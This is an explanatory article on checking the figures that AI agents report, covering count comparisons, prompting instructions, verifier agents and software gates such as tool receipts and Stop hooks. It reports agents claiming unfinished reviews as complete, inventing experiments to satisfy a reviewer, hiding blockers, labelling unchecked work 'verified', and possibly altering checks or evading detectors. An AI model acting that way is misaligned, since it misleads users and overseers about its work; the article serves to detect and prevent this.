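Sometimes reading a tool's whole output isn't enough, because the output leaves out the tool's limits. The archive assistant that Jeffries studied had a second tool for finding a word inside one document. It searched no more than the first million characters, but when it found nothing, it returned the message "Searched the FULL text". In one document, the word Jeffries looked for began 72 characters past the limit. When models answered questions from outputs like this one, all 120 answers claimed more than the search supported. After Jeffries changed the wording to state the limit and warn against concluding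 that the word was absent, 9 of 120 answers did.

### Comparing the count with an expected number

An agent can't interpret a record count without knowing how many records there should be. It has to get the expected number from somewhere other than the results, such as the task list in the CSV example. Claude Fable 5's "41/41" broke this rule because its expected number came from the launch script.

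Comparing names is safer than comparing totals, because duplicate records can offset missing tasks in the total. The CSV file has 120 records, and the task list has 118 tasks. The file contains four duplicates and is missing two tasks, but the totals show only a surplus of two records. If four tasks had been missing, the totals would have matched.

In the main case in *Silent Success*, nobody made the comparison. Jeon describes a release gate, a program that checks a new version of some software and blocks it if a check fails. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, even though it had run neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency checks. One of the databases was not ready, so every check that used it ended in an error. The gate ignored those checks and found no violations in the remaining results. It kept passing new versions this way for about two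 weeks. The only visible sign of trouble was the short running time, which most people would take as good news.

The repaired gate counts the defined checks and compares that number with how many ran, so nobody has to update a fixed total when they add a check. Besides pass and violation, it has the verdict "unable to determine", which it treats as a failure. On the next run, it again completed only six of eight checks and blocked the release. It passed only when the counts had reached eight of eight and seven of seven.

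Jeon also recommends testing every such program with an input in which nothing runs. A rule that looks only for violations will pass that input, because no check ran that could find one. Six of the eleven tests that came with the repair failed on the old code for this reason.

The repaired gate confirms only that the checks ran. One of the system's detectors was working by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped detecting anything, the gate would still have passed the release. Jeon then found the original fault in a program written to keep confidential terms out of the paper's own files. When the only changed file was one it skipped, the program found no violations and passed. It also ignored deleted files, so it once reported three out of three when four files had changed. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the first problem and found it only by running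 the program.

A count can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into a table and then deleted the notes. The author counted 474 deletions, which matched the agent's report. Four files that the agent had said it kept were still there, and about eight rows of the table agreed with the original notes. All of these checks passed, but 196 links were missing.

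The agent's program had copied only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. When the author corrected this, the table grew from 723 rows to 919. Checking more of the original rows would have been an inefficient way to find the problem, since the missing links had no rows. Looking up each link from the notes in the table would have revealed all 196 missing links. The author could recover them because the deleted files were still in the project's version history. This was a single clean-up of one person's notes, but an agent can lose data in the same way whenever it converts from one format to another.

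An agent's account of what it has read needs the same kind of comparison. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough to fit in their context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. A program can find unread files by comparing the files in the folder with those whose contents reached the model. The study counted a file as read if the agent had read even one line, so a program that also compared the number of lines would find more gaps.

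Published scores often lack the information readers need for such a comparison. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories of code for training and testing AI systems. None reports the number of failed, errored and skipped runs next to the main score. Most drop at least some failures without a visible count, and others fold them into the score or record them somewhere less prominent. If the CSV example came from one of these repositories, the reader might see only "79.1%".

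### Reporting the figure with its query and time

The agent should record how it got each figure. Jeon's rule is to attach a method and a time to every figure and to keep the query word for word. The query settles most disputes about definitions, because anyone can see whether it counted lines or attempts and whether it removed duplicates.

The time of a count matters because files change. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a command that the software reported as having timed out after three seconds, although it kept running and finished its work. An agent that counted the output right after the timeout message might have counted a file that was still growing. A hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets a later reader check whether a recount uses the same data, because it will almost certainly change if anything in the file does. The example search program that accompanies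 *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* saves a hash with each result, along with the search terms, the number of records and whether the result is complete.

Masters and colleagues propose a similar record for test scores, which they call a drops manifest. It lists the rows and fields that a calculation used and the filters that it applied, so a reader can see what it left out. For the CSV file, the manifest would mention the four copies that the agent removed and the two tasks that have no record. Most readers won't open a manifest, so the important exclusions belong in the report as well:

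> Of the 118 tasks on the list, 87 passed (73.7%), 23 failed, 6 errored and 2 have no record. These counts come from running count.py on results.csv at 14:10 UTC on 5 December 2026, after four duplicate rows were removed.

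## Does telling an agent to check make it check?

Telling an agent to check its figures is easy and helps, but not reliably enough for a reader to trust a figure because of the instruction alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that such instructions make their models' reports more honest, though neither gives a separate result for figures. In at least one research system, an agent kept inventing results after its developers told it not to.

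### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* is a guide for developers building agents on that model, which is two releases older than the current Claude Fable 5.2. For long unsupervised runs, the guide recommends an instruction that begins "Before reporting progress, audit each claim against a tool result from this session." The rest of the instruction tells the model to report only work it has evidence for and to say when tests failed, steps were skipped, or something isn't verified yet.

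Anthropic says this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its testing, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of fabrication with and without the instruction, so the fall could have been from 40% to 2% or from 3% to 0.2%. It also doesn't describe the tasks or explain how Anthropic decided that a report was fabricated.

The lack of a separate result for figures matters most here, because the instruction could have a large effect on status reports and a small one on figures. A fabricated status report describes work the agent didn't do, whereas many false figures come from agents that did the work but misattributed a figure.

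Its wording gives some idea of what it would catch. An agent that audited "Pending todos: 6 → 14" would have looked for a directory listing and found none. But the agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" had a real tool result from the same session, and that result described the old version of the code. An audit could easily have passed that claim.

The instruction doesn't appear in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic may not have abandoned it, since the newer guide says that prompts written for Fable 5 should work on Fable 5.1 without changes. The closest new wording tells the model that when some of the work is blocked, it should finish everything else and "say exactly what you left out and why".

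Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "final reports" among the topics in Fable 5.2's own guide, but doesn't quote an instruction. It also advises developers that if a technique names a model, they should treat it as measured on that model and test it before using it on another. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 says the model verifies its changes "without much pushing", which is a sales claim rather than a measurement.

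*Prompting best practices* also contains a stricter instruction for agents that handle payments or figures that other people rely on. The model may say that it did a check "only if a tool result in this session showed it before you acted". Otherwise, it must name whoever told it about the check. In a report, it must keep the figures shown in the documents on file. If a person asks for a change that the documents don't support, the model can make it only in a separate, labelled version.

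Anthropic says that this block of text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and it recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

### A five-step skill

Developers can also package a checking rule as a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. A widely copied example is *verification-before-completion* (Vincent, 2026), from *Superpowers*, a public collection of skills for coding agents by Jesse Vincent and others at the company Prime Radiant. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, the collection's repository dates to October 2025.

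The skill has five steps:

1. Identify the command that would prove the claim.
2. Run the whole command again.
3. Read all of the output, including the exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), and count the failures.
4. Verify that the output confirms the claim, and if it doesn't, report the actual status.
5. Only then make the claim, together with the evidence.

To check the pass rate in the CSV example, the agent would choose the counting script, run it on the current file, and read the whole output, including the names of the two tasks without a record. It would then compare its draft sentence with that output before reporting that 87 of 118 tasks passed.

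Vincent requires fresher evidence than Anthropic does. Anthropic accepts any tool result from the session, which may have lasted for days, whereas Vincent forbids an agent to say that a test passes unless it ran the test "in this message". The skill also lists evidence that isn't good enough. An earlier test run doesn't show that the tests pass now, and another agent's report of success doesn't show that it changed anything, so the agent has to look at the changes themselves. Another table gives replies to excuses such as "I'm confident" and "Just this once".

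An agent can run a fresh check and still test the wrong thing. If the agent with the "deployed and healthy" service had repeated its health check, the old version would have responded again. The skill is also meant for claims that work is complete, fixed or passing, so an agent might not load it before writing a figure in a report.

Vincent calls the five steps a "Gate Function", but no software blocks the claim if the agent skips one. The *Superpowers* page describes its skills as "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions", but that is also an instruction an agent can fail to follow. The project has tests of how agents behave with its skills, though the page gives no results for this skill.

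### When the instruction was not enough

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an instruction not to fabricate often failed. The system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. Its coding agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and Claude Code also did most of the writing.

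An AI reviewer read each draft, and the writing agent revised the paper in response. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes), the agent often invented some. The experiments were over by then, so an honest agent would have had to leave the criticism unanswered. The invented studies raised the paper's review score.

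Miyai and colleagues then told the agent what to do if feedback called for a new experiment or for data it didn't have: "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." The agent still tended to invent them unless it also had enough correct information about the real experiments. It did better with structured summaries of each experiment's settings and outcome, which gave it real results to report.

The problem remained even with both measures. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers, picked three they considered high-quality, and compared them with the code and results. At least two of the three described minor experiments that were never run. The invented experiments were in the ablations and analysis, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. An automated reviewer gave some of the papers they didn't pick higher scores, but those papers contained more false values and claims.

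This evidence is also limited because Miyai and colleagues don't count fabrications before and after each change, and Claude Sonnet 4 is several generations behind Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's instruction gives the model something to look for and something honest to write if it finds nothing, while the instruction in Jr. AI Scientist consists mainly of prohibitions. Neither source compares the two wordings on the same model, so the better result could come from the newer model, the better instruction or the different task.

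The papers in *Into the Unknown* suggest that the model matters a great deal. All nine agents had the same instruction about log entries, yet Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted its evidence in far fewer papers than Claude Opus 5 did. Because no agent worked without the instruction, these results can't show how much the instruction helped.

Newer models don't always disclose problems more often, however. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

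Such an omission can make a figure misleading even when the arithmetic is right. For instance, an agent might average nine files of results and not mention that it couldn't open the tenth. OpenAI's result is good evidence that instructions still help with recent models, and a reason to test an agent's reports again after switching to a new model.

### Why an agent may not follow the rule

An agent told to check a figure can write "verified" without calling a tool. The reader of the report sees only the word, not whether the agent did the check, as with the "cross-verified" references on psychotherapy. Anthropic describes a related fault in Fable 5, which occasionally ends its turn deep in a long session by saying it will now run something, without making the tool call. Once a "verified" label is in a shared file, other agents may copy it as if it were evidence.

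Whether an agent checks also depends on its effort level, a setting developers can choose that controls how much a model thinks and does before it answers. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends raising the effort level if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 at low effort is more likely than its predecessor to answer from memory instead of searching. The same instruction may work well at one effort level and poorly at another.

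Long sessions also weaken instructions through compaction, which summarises earlier conversation to make room. According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1, compaction can drop constraints and exact details. A rule the user typed in the first hour may disappear, along with the tool results the agent needs for its audit. OpenAI makes a similar point in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and now lets the model keep notes in Codex that carry over from one context window to the next. These notes can preserve a figure, but the agent still has to recount to check it.

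Developers can repeat the rule to keep it from getting lost. For a coding agent called Pi, *Superpowers* reinserts its opening instructions after each compaction. Anthropic describes a type of message that software can send after every round of tool results, with only the latest copy visible to the model. Anthropic recommends this for a reminder about making several tool calls at once, but a rule about figures could be sent the same way.

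Other instructions can conflict with the rule. In the same guide that recommends the audit, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 "Do not re-derive facts already established in the conversation", to stop it from overplanning when a task is ambiguous. The two instructions are compatible if a tool result established the fact and nothing has changed since, because the agent can look back at the result. They conflict when the file may have changed, or when the "fact" is only something the agent said earlier. For example, an agent that has already reported six pending todos could treat that number as established and add to it, when it should list the directory again.

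Advice about brevity can have a similar effect. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next. An agent following this instruction could omit the six errored tasks and the two with no record, and report only that 87 passed.

Developers may also delete a checking rule while tidying up. Anthropic says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. It reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) for its more advanced models. Anthropic generally recommends asking Claude to check its own work, but it advises developers to remove those instructions for Claude Opus 5, because that model already checks well and the instructions use extra time and tokens.

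This advice is sensible if the model checks without being asked, and a team can easily test that. It can put a wrong total in a project's notes, ask for a report, and see whether the agent counts the files or repeats the total. If the agent repeats it, the team should keep the rule.

A developer can also settle the conflicts in the rule itself:

> Before you put a figure in the report, compute it from the source file with a command, even if it already appears in this conversation or your notes. Save the command and its output in counts.log. If you cannot recompute a figure, write "not rechecked" beside it.

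This wording explicitly exempts checking from any rule against repeating work, and it gives the agent an honest alternative to claiming a check it didn't run. It also leaves a log that someone can inspect. An agent can still ignore the instruction or type invented output into the log.

### Asking a second agent

Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 also says that separate verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique", and suggests having them check the work at regular intervals during a long run. Each verifier is another instance of the model that starts without the first agent's conversation. Anthropic again gives no numbers, but the claim is plausible. An agent that rereads its own report still has in its context the reasoning that led to the mistake, and perhaps several repetitions of the wrong figure.

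Jr. AI Scientist shows how both kinds of review can fail. The writing agent reviewed its own draft for consistency between the text and the results, and the system repeated its round of reviews three times, but invented experiments remained in the draft. The AI reviewer had a fresh context but saw only the paper, so it could not tell that an ablation study was invented. Its request for more studies had prompted the inventions. Miyai and colleagues conclude that a reviewing agent needs access to the code and result files as well as the manuscript.

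A verifier needs the source file and a clear definition of what to count. If it receives only the sentence "87 of 118 tasks passed" and the first agent's saved output, it can confirm that the two agree, but it can't discover that the output came from an old version of the file. It is also safer to withhold the first agent's answer until the verifier has produced its own.

The verifier is also following a written instruction, and it can write "confirmed" without opening any files. Its record of tool calls shows whether it ran a count. A person can read that record, or software can check it and hold back the report if the count is missing.

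## How can software enforce the check?

A gate is software that holds back a report or a claim until it passes a check. Its main advantage over a written instruction is that it runs even if the model skips the check. A gate can act before the model writes, while the model is using tools, when a figure is about to reach a reader, or after the report is complete.

### Numbers that the model never types

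A model can't mistype a number that a script inserts. Sweave and knitr insert numbers by script for human authors. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on an open-source program that records AI agents' runs, uses the same method, and its first rule is "Numbers are generated, not typed."

The text is in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets an author define macros, which are names that the software replaces with stored values. Before each build, a script called `verify_facts.py` runs a series of probes, small pieces of code that each count one thing in the program's files, and stores each result as a macro. The author types a macro's name instead of the number, and LaTeX fills in the stored count, as in "16,721 test functions".

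For the CSV example, the stored values and the sentence that uses them could look like this:

```latex
\newcommand{\passed}{87}
\newcommand{\listed}{118}
\newcommand{\passrate}{73.7}

\passed{} of \listed{} tasks passed (\passrate\%).
```

If the results file changes, the next build updates the sentence.

The build stops if a probe returns nothing. Without this rule, a probe that looked in a renamed folder could leave a gap where the figure should be. But the rule doesn't catch a probe that returns the wrong number. NovaFabric's design decisions are numbered up to 317, but only 299 records exist. A probe that took the last number as the total would be 18 too high, and the build would still go ahead.

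Readers can repeat nearly all the counts, because Seyedkazemi Ardebili also published a script that runs the same probes on the public source code. The exception is the 299, which they can't check because it comes from private records.

The method covers only counts, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili doesn't measure how many errors it prevents. The first edition of the report listed seven levels of recording detail, but the code has four. Only two of those currently change what the program records, so a count generated from the code would have been correct but misleading. Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked statements about behaviour against the code by hand. An AI reviewer then checked about 85 claims in the finished text and found more discrepancies.

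An agent could also type digits instead of using the macros. A second script could catch this by searching the text for digits outside macros, but it would need exceptions for dates and version numbers.

### Claims fixed before the model writes

A macro sets the number, but the model still chooses which numbers to mention and how to describe them. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents claim-locked reporting, a method that also removes those choices by settling every claim a report may make before the model starts writing.

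Their main example is a brain-imaging study of 248 obese people and 180 people of normal weight. It measured how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together. The 246 regions form 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 pairs, and 10,041 of them, about a third, differed significantly between the groups. But body mass index (BMI) had determined each person's group. After Fan and colleagues added each person's BMI to the analysis, only 8 pairs still differed.

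A report could state that 10,041 connections differ between the groups, and the number would pass any check. But the report would mislead readers if it presented the difference as an effect of obesity beyond that of BMI. Fan and colleagues use the case only to test their method and draw no conclusion about obesity from it.

The method has five steps:

1. A claim builder reads the finished statistical results and writes a claim ledger, which lists the claims that the report may make. It creates a claim only if it can point to the results behind it.
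2. A risk auditor compares each claim with a list of known statistical pitfalls and flags any that apply.
3. A policy controller lowers the permitted strength of a flagged claim or bans the claim. It can never raise the strength.
4. An ordinary program prints the numbers, tables and direction labels from the ledger.
5. The language model writes short linking passages and receives the restrictions as instructions.

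The ledger entry for the brain-imaging result contains roughly this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The results with and without BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041, 8 and a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | The effect disappears after adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

Because both counts belong to one claim, the program can't print the 10,041 without the 8.

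Fan and colleagues mainly tested whether repeated runs on the same evidence produce the same numbers. They calculated a score by dividing the count of numbers that reports had in common by the count of all the different numbers in those reports. They used the brain-imaging data and 200 clinical trial results.

| Method | Brain imaging | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 74.7% |
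| Model writes, then checks and rewrites | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| Model chooses numbers for a fixed template | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The high scores in the last row are expected, since a program prints the same ledger every time. The test also counts two numbers as matching if they are within 5% of each other, so 10,041 would match 10,400. The gap of 37.4 points over the template is more informative, because a program prints the template's numbers too. That gap comes from only 20 brain-imaging reports per method, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 59.7 points.

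The ledger alone accounts for much of the gain. When the model worked from the ledger but typed the numbers itself, the brain-imaging score was 85.0%, and printing them by program raised it to 98.0%. The risk auditor and policy controller hardly affected the numbers, but they reduced overconfident sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report. Some overconfident sentences remain because the model still writes the linking text, where only instructions constrain it.

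Reviewers also checked whether 120 clinical-trial reports per method correctly stated the direction of the result, such as an increase or a decrease. With the template, 17 reports reversed it. With claim-locked reporting, none did, though four were unclear. The dataset supplied the correct direction in advance, so the test shows only that the method preserves a direction it is given. The test also left out trials that found no significant difference, which are easy to misreport.

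Claim-locked reporting scored worse than the template on an automatic check for unsupported numbers in the trial reports (0.23 against 0.11, where lower is better). Fan and colleagues then examined the flags by hand and found no invented statistical results in the claim-locked reports, compared with about 2.5% for the template. Claim-locked reporting also came last on FActScore, which measures whether a source supports each statement in a text. But FActScore gave zero to a correct report of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, and full marks to a report that reversed a result while reusing its numbers. The hand review is better evidence than either automatic score.

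Claim-locked reporting was also faster. A brain-imaging report took 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for writing and then checking. These times leave out the work of designing a ledger and a list of pitfalls for each new field. The method also doesn't check the statistical results, so a mistake in the analysis ends up in the report.

### Receipts for tool calls

Claim-locked reporting has to start from finished results. An agent that answers questions about someone's email has no results until it calls a tool, so the check has to begin with the tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a signed receipt for every call.

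The software that runs the tool creates the receipt. It records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, selected facts such as the senders' names, and hashes of the input and output. It then adds a signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a code that nobody can produce without the secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

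The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source or a report that nothing was found, and cites the receipt that supports it. A program then looks up the receipt. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program detects the mismatch. A claim that there were no emails passes only if the receipt records zero. Depending on the settings, the software blocks a faulty answer or delivers it with a warning.

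Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 answers with deliberate errors and 600 correct ones, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

| Error in the answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

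The check added about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught only 45% of errors and took three to five seconds longer.

These rates are approximate at best, because the overall detection rate doesn't match the rates for each type of error. Each type appears 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of the six, 87.2%, but Basu reports 91%. The errors are also artificial, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. Basu made the wrong counts by editing correct answers, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails".

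The system missed about one wrong count in eight. Comparing two numbers should never fail, but a program that checks prose has to find the numbers in the text first. Basu attributes some of the misses to number formats. Chinese groups large numbers in ten thousands, and the program sometimes misread them.

The signature formula, as printed, also omits the result count, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change the count from three to five, and the signature would still be valid. The model can't edit the receipts, and adding the count to the formula would fix the problem.

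A receipt is only as reliable as the tool behind it. In the archive that Jeffries studied, a receipt would have recorded 20 documents, and the agent's false claim would have passed the check. Receipts are also better suited to tools that return a list. A counting script outputs plain text, so someone has to write code to extract the 87 and store it as a fact.

### Marks on verified numbers

Software can also check a number just before displaying it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, by Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank, describes a method that marks a number as verified only if it matches a stored claim. Each claim contains an identifier, what the number measures, the country or other subject, the date, the value, the unit and details such as the dataset's version.

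The model has to put a tag around each number with the identifier of its claim. The display software looks up the claim and compares the values under a stated policy, which may allow:

- an exact match only
- rounding to a set number of decimal places
- equivalent forms, such as "K" for thousands
- a margin of error, if the text includes a word such as "about"

A number that passes gets a visible mark, one that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag gets neither. The display software adds the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing "verified" or a tick.

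In Solatorio's example, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The World Bank's database gives 5.69201612823412%, and the model answers 5.69%. The exact-match policy flags this correctly rounded answer with a warning, so most uses will need a policy that allows some rounding.

However, the rounding rule is too loose because it rounds both the model's number and the stored value before comparing them. If the policy allows whole numbers, a model could report growth of 6.4% when the stored value is 5.7%, and the software would mark it as verified because both round to 6. It would be safer to round only the stored value and require the model to write exactly that rounded number.

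Solatorio proves that a marked number always matches its claim under the policy. The proof doesn't cover how often models tag their numbers, and the paper has no measurements of this beyond a remark that early experiments gave "reasonable recall". If a model tags few of its numbers, readers will see mostly unmarked ones and may learn to ignore the marks. The method also assumes the database is correct. The World Bank has published the code in its *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository and suggests using it for official statistics and financial reports, among other things.

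### A gate on the final answer

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), a system for financial research, goes further and can withhold an answer. Much of its work is running backtests, which simulate a trading strategy on past data. Different backtests often produce similar figures, so the system links each figure to the run that produced it.

The model's draft includes hidden declarations that link each number to a tool call, a field or a run. The surrounding software keeps separate evidence, consisting of tool results and files from the backtesting program. It excludes any file the model wrote or edited, even if the contents are identical to a genuine one, because the model could otherwise write a number into a file and then cite that file.

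The software then compares each number with the run named in the declaration. If the model calculated a number from other numbers, the software checks the calculation and looks for evidence for each input. When a check fails, the agent can correct the reference, look up more evidence or revise the draft. If the agent runs out of attempts, the software removes the unsupported figures and checks the remaining text. If that text also fails, the software returns a fallback message.

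Wu and colleagues tested the check on 24 prepared claims about two backtests, and it judged all of them correctly. A simpler check that only looked for the value in either run accepted all eight claims that attributed one run's value to the other.

They also ran four complete tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In all four, the agent calculated and saved exactly the right results, but only one answer reached the user in full. Two answers were missing figures that the software had marked as unsupported, and the last did not confirm results that the system had saved correctly. Four tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a strict gate can keep correct information from the user. The agents had saved their results within 21 seconds. The tasks took up to 57 seconds in total, and most of the time after saving was spent checking and revising drafts.

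### Hooks that stop an agent from finishing

Developers can build a simpler gate into a coding agent they already use. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks for Claude Code, which are programs or other checks that run at set points in a session. A Stop hook runs when the agent finishes its response and receives the text of the final message. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code passes the hook's error message to the model and makes the model keep working.

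Suppose a script called `summary.py` counts the tasks in the CSV file and prints "Of the 118 tasks on the list, 87 passed". This hook refuses any final message that doesn't contain that sentence:

```python
import json, subprocess, sys

report = json.load(sys.stdin)["last_assistant_message"]
run = subprocess.run(["python3", "summary.py"],
                     capture_output=True, text=True)
expected = run.stdout.strip()

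if run.returncode != 0 or not expected:
    print("summary.py failed, so the count is unchecked.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
if expected not in report:
    print(f"The report must include: {expected}", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The first test is easy to forget, but without it the hook would approve any report whenever `summary.py` printed nothing, because Python finds an empty string in every text. The hook runs every time the agent finishes a response, so it suits an unattended job that ends in a report. In an ordinary conversation, it would reject even a simple question to the user.

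After the gate blocks an agent eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and lets the agent finish. The count resets to zero whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent reaches the limit only if it keeps rewording its answer without investigating further. Developers can raise the limit. They can also add a TaskCompleted hook to block an agent from marking a task as complete.

Changing the check may be easier for an agent than correcting the report. Anthropic recommends a hook that blocks edits to test files while an agent is fixing code, and the same protection makes sense for `summary.py` and the results file. The hook needs to cover shell commands as well as the editing tools, because an agent can overwrite a file with either.

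Anthropic also advises having the agent paste the literal output of its checks for a reviewer, though the session transcript is safer evidence.

### A second model that reads the report

Someone has to decide in advance what each of these gates will check, whereas a model that reads the finished report can look for any kind of false claim. Yang and colleagues built such a detector, FaithDetector, from the patterns they found in coding agents' reports.

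FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives only the report and the record of everything the agent did before writing it. It picks out the claims that the record can confirm or refute, checks them against it, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The baseline was the same model, given the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

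The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of cases found), and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
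| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

Using the same underlying model, a more detailed procedure found 132 more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues didn't test which part of the procedure made the difference.

In one false alarm, the agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs software packages, had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The file wasn't there before the command ran, and the command normally creates it. The human reviewers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. A strict reader might flag it too, since one more command would have shown whether the file existed.

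Yang and colleagues don't break down their results by type of claim, so the results don't show how well FaithDetector catches wrong figures. The detector also works from the agent's records and doesn't recount the files. Yang and colleagues say it should support human review, not replace it. They also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

### What still gets through

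The designs differ in what happens to a figure that fails.

| Design | After a failed check |
|---|---|
| Script-generated numbers | The build stops if a probe returns nothing |
| Claim-locked reporting | The report omits the claim or words it more cautiously |
| Tool receipts | The software blocks the answer or adds a warning |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | The number appears without a mark or with a warning |
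| Vibe-Trading | The agent revises the draft, or the software removes the figure or withholds the answer |
| Stop hook | The agent has to continue, up to a limit |
| FaithDetector | A reviewer receives the claim and the evidence |

Several of these methods depend on the model's cooperation. In Basu's tests, Claude models added the required labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as unsupported, though it can still catch some wrong counts in such an answer. Proof-Carrying Numbers displays an untagged number without a mark, and a LaTeX build prints typed digits like any other text.

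Derived figures, such as the 73.7% pass rate, are easiest to handle before writing, because a script can calculate them along with the counts. Solatorio leaves derived figures to future work, so if a model divides 87 by 118 itself, the result has no claim to match. Storing the rate as a separate claim would solve this. Vibe-Trading can check the division, but it might also accept 87/110, since there could be evidence for both 87 and 110.

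A correct number can have the wrong unit. In both option-pricing tasks, Vibe-Trading's agent reported theta, the rate at which an option's price changes over time, as a change per year when the tool had calculated it per day. Solatorio's sample prompt has a similar weakness. It tags a figure for the Philippines' economy but leaves "USD" outside the tag, so the number would still match if the model wrote "pesos" instead.

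The prose around a figure can be false even when the figure and unit are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives an example. While helping to prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the study. One was that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps, although it did. Sánchez couldn't tell from the tone which parts were true, and found the errors by questioning inconsistencies and checking the documents. This is a single case, but a gate that checked only the numbers would have approved every table. Claim-locked reporting restricts such prose, and FaithDetector at least analyzes it.

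A gate checks only the text that passes through it. Wu and colleagues note that their check doesn't automatically cover report files that tools generate. A Stop hook that reads the final message doesn't cover those files either. In the todo case, it could have corrected the agent's reply and left the wrong total in STATE.md.

A check on a subagent's final message may miss its report. In recent versions of Claude Code, some subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) deliver their report through a tool call before they stop. The hook that runs when they stop receives only their closing remarks, so the check has to run on the tool call.

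## Is it enough that the number appears in the file?

Finding a number in an agent's files isn't enough, because a misattributed figure is in them too. A value match checks only whether the reported number occurs somewhere in the files, so it will accept a misattributed figure.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu et al., 2026) describes SAGE, a research agent that compares the numbers in its tables with a register of measured results and blanks out any it can't verify. This stops numbers that no experiment produced. But unless the software also checks which experiment each cell describes, an existing method's score could appear in the new method's row and still pass.

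Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often a value match is wrong. They used the 135 agent-written papers that Lee and colleagues had released with the code, logs and result files for each one.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues started with the AI judge's verdicts. The judge had graded every paper four times, producing 540 judgments. Combining the four gradings of each paper left 2,376 separate decisions about integrity, of which 469 were failures.

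| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what stayed fixed | 32% |
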